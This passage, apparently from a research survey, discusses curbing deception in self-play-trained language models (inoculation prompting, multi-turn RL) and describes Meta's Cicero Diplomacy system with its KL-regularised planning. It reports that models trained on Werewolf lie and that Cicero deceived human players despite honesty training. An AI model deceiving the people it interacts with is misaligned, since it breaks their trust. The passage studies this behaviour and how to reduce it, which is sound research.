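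Developers may be able to limit the spread through the prompts they use in training. Anthropic describes a method called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. The rules of Werewolf already tell players to lie, which may help explain why He and colleagues saw no drop in truthfulness. The effect is hard to predict from a prompt's wording, and in some cases it weakens with longer training. Developers can also reward models for deceiving less, as *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) does by training them over whole conversations.

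### Cicero and the human players

Cicero, an earlier system, played against people, which neither OMAR nor the models of He and colleagues did. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022) built it for a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and then move at the same time. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game.

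Meta AI taught Cicero to talk by training a language model with 2.7 billion parameters on more than 40,000 human games of Diplomacy, not through self-play. A separate planning system used the board and the conversation to predict what the other players would do, then chose moves. The language model wrote messages to fit those moves.

The planning had to stay close to human play too, because self-play can produce private conventions in moves as well as in language. Two copies of a model might both treat an undefended border as an offer of peace, when a person would see a chance to attack. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), which studied a version of the game without messages, found that self-play easily drifted away from strategies that work with human-like players, and that stopping early helped.

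The remedy resembles the KL penalty for language drift, but applies to moves. The planner looks for a strategy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{human}})$$

where $u$ is the expected result and $\pi_{\text{human}}$ is a model that imitates people. Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), a player with $\lambda=0.1$ predicted human moves as well as pure imitation did and scored much higher. With $\lambda=0.001$, it was at least as strong as planning without the penalty and still far more human-like. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added this penalty to self-play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, their two agents had higher average scores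 than everyone else who played more than two games.

Agents don't always need human data. *Student of Games* mentions agents that learned without it to work well with people in the cooking game Overcooked, and self-play from scratch reached human level in two-player Diplomacy, where players can't form alliances. Human data also doesn't guarantee honesty. Cicero's developers trained it to be honest, but Casey and colleagues cite later work showing that it still deceived other players.
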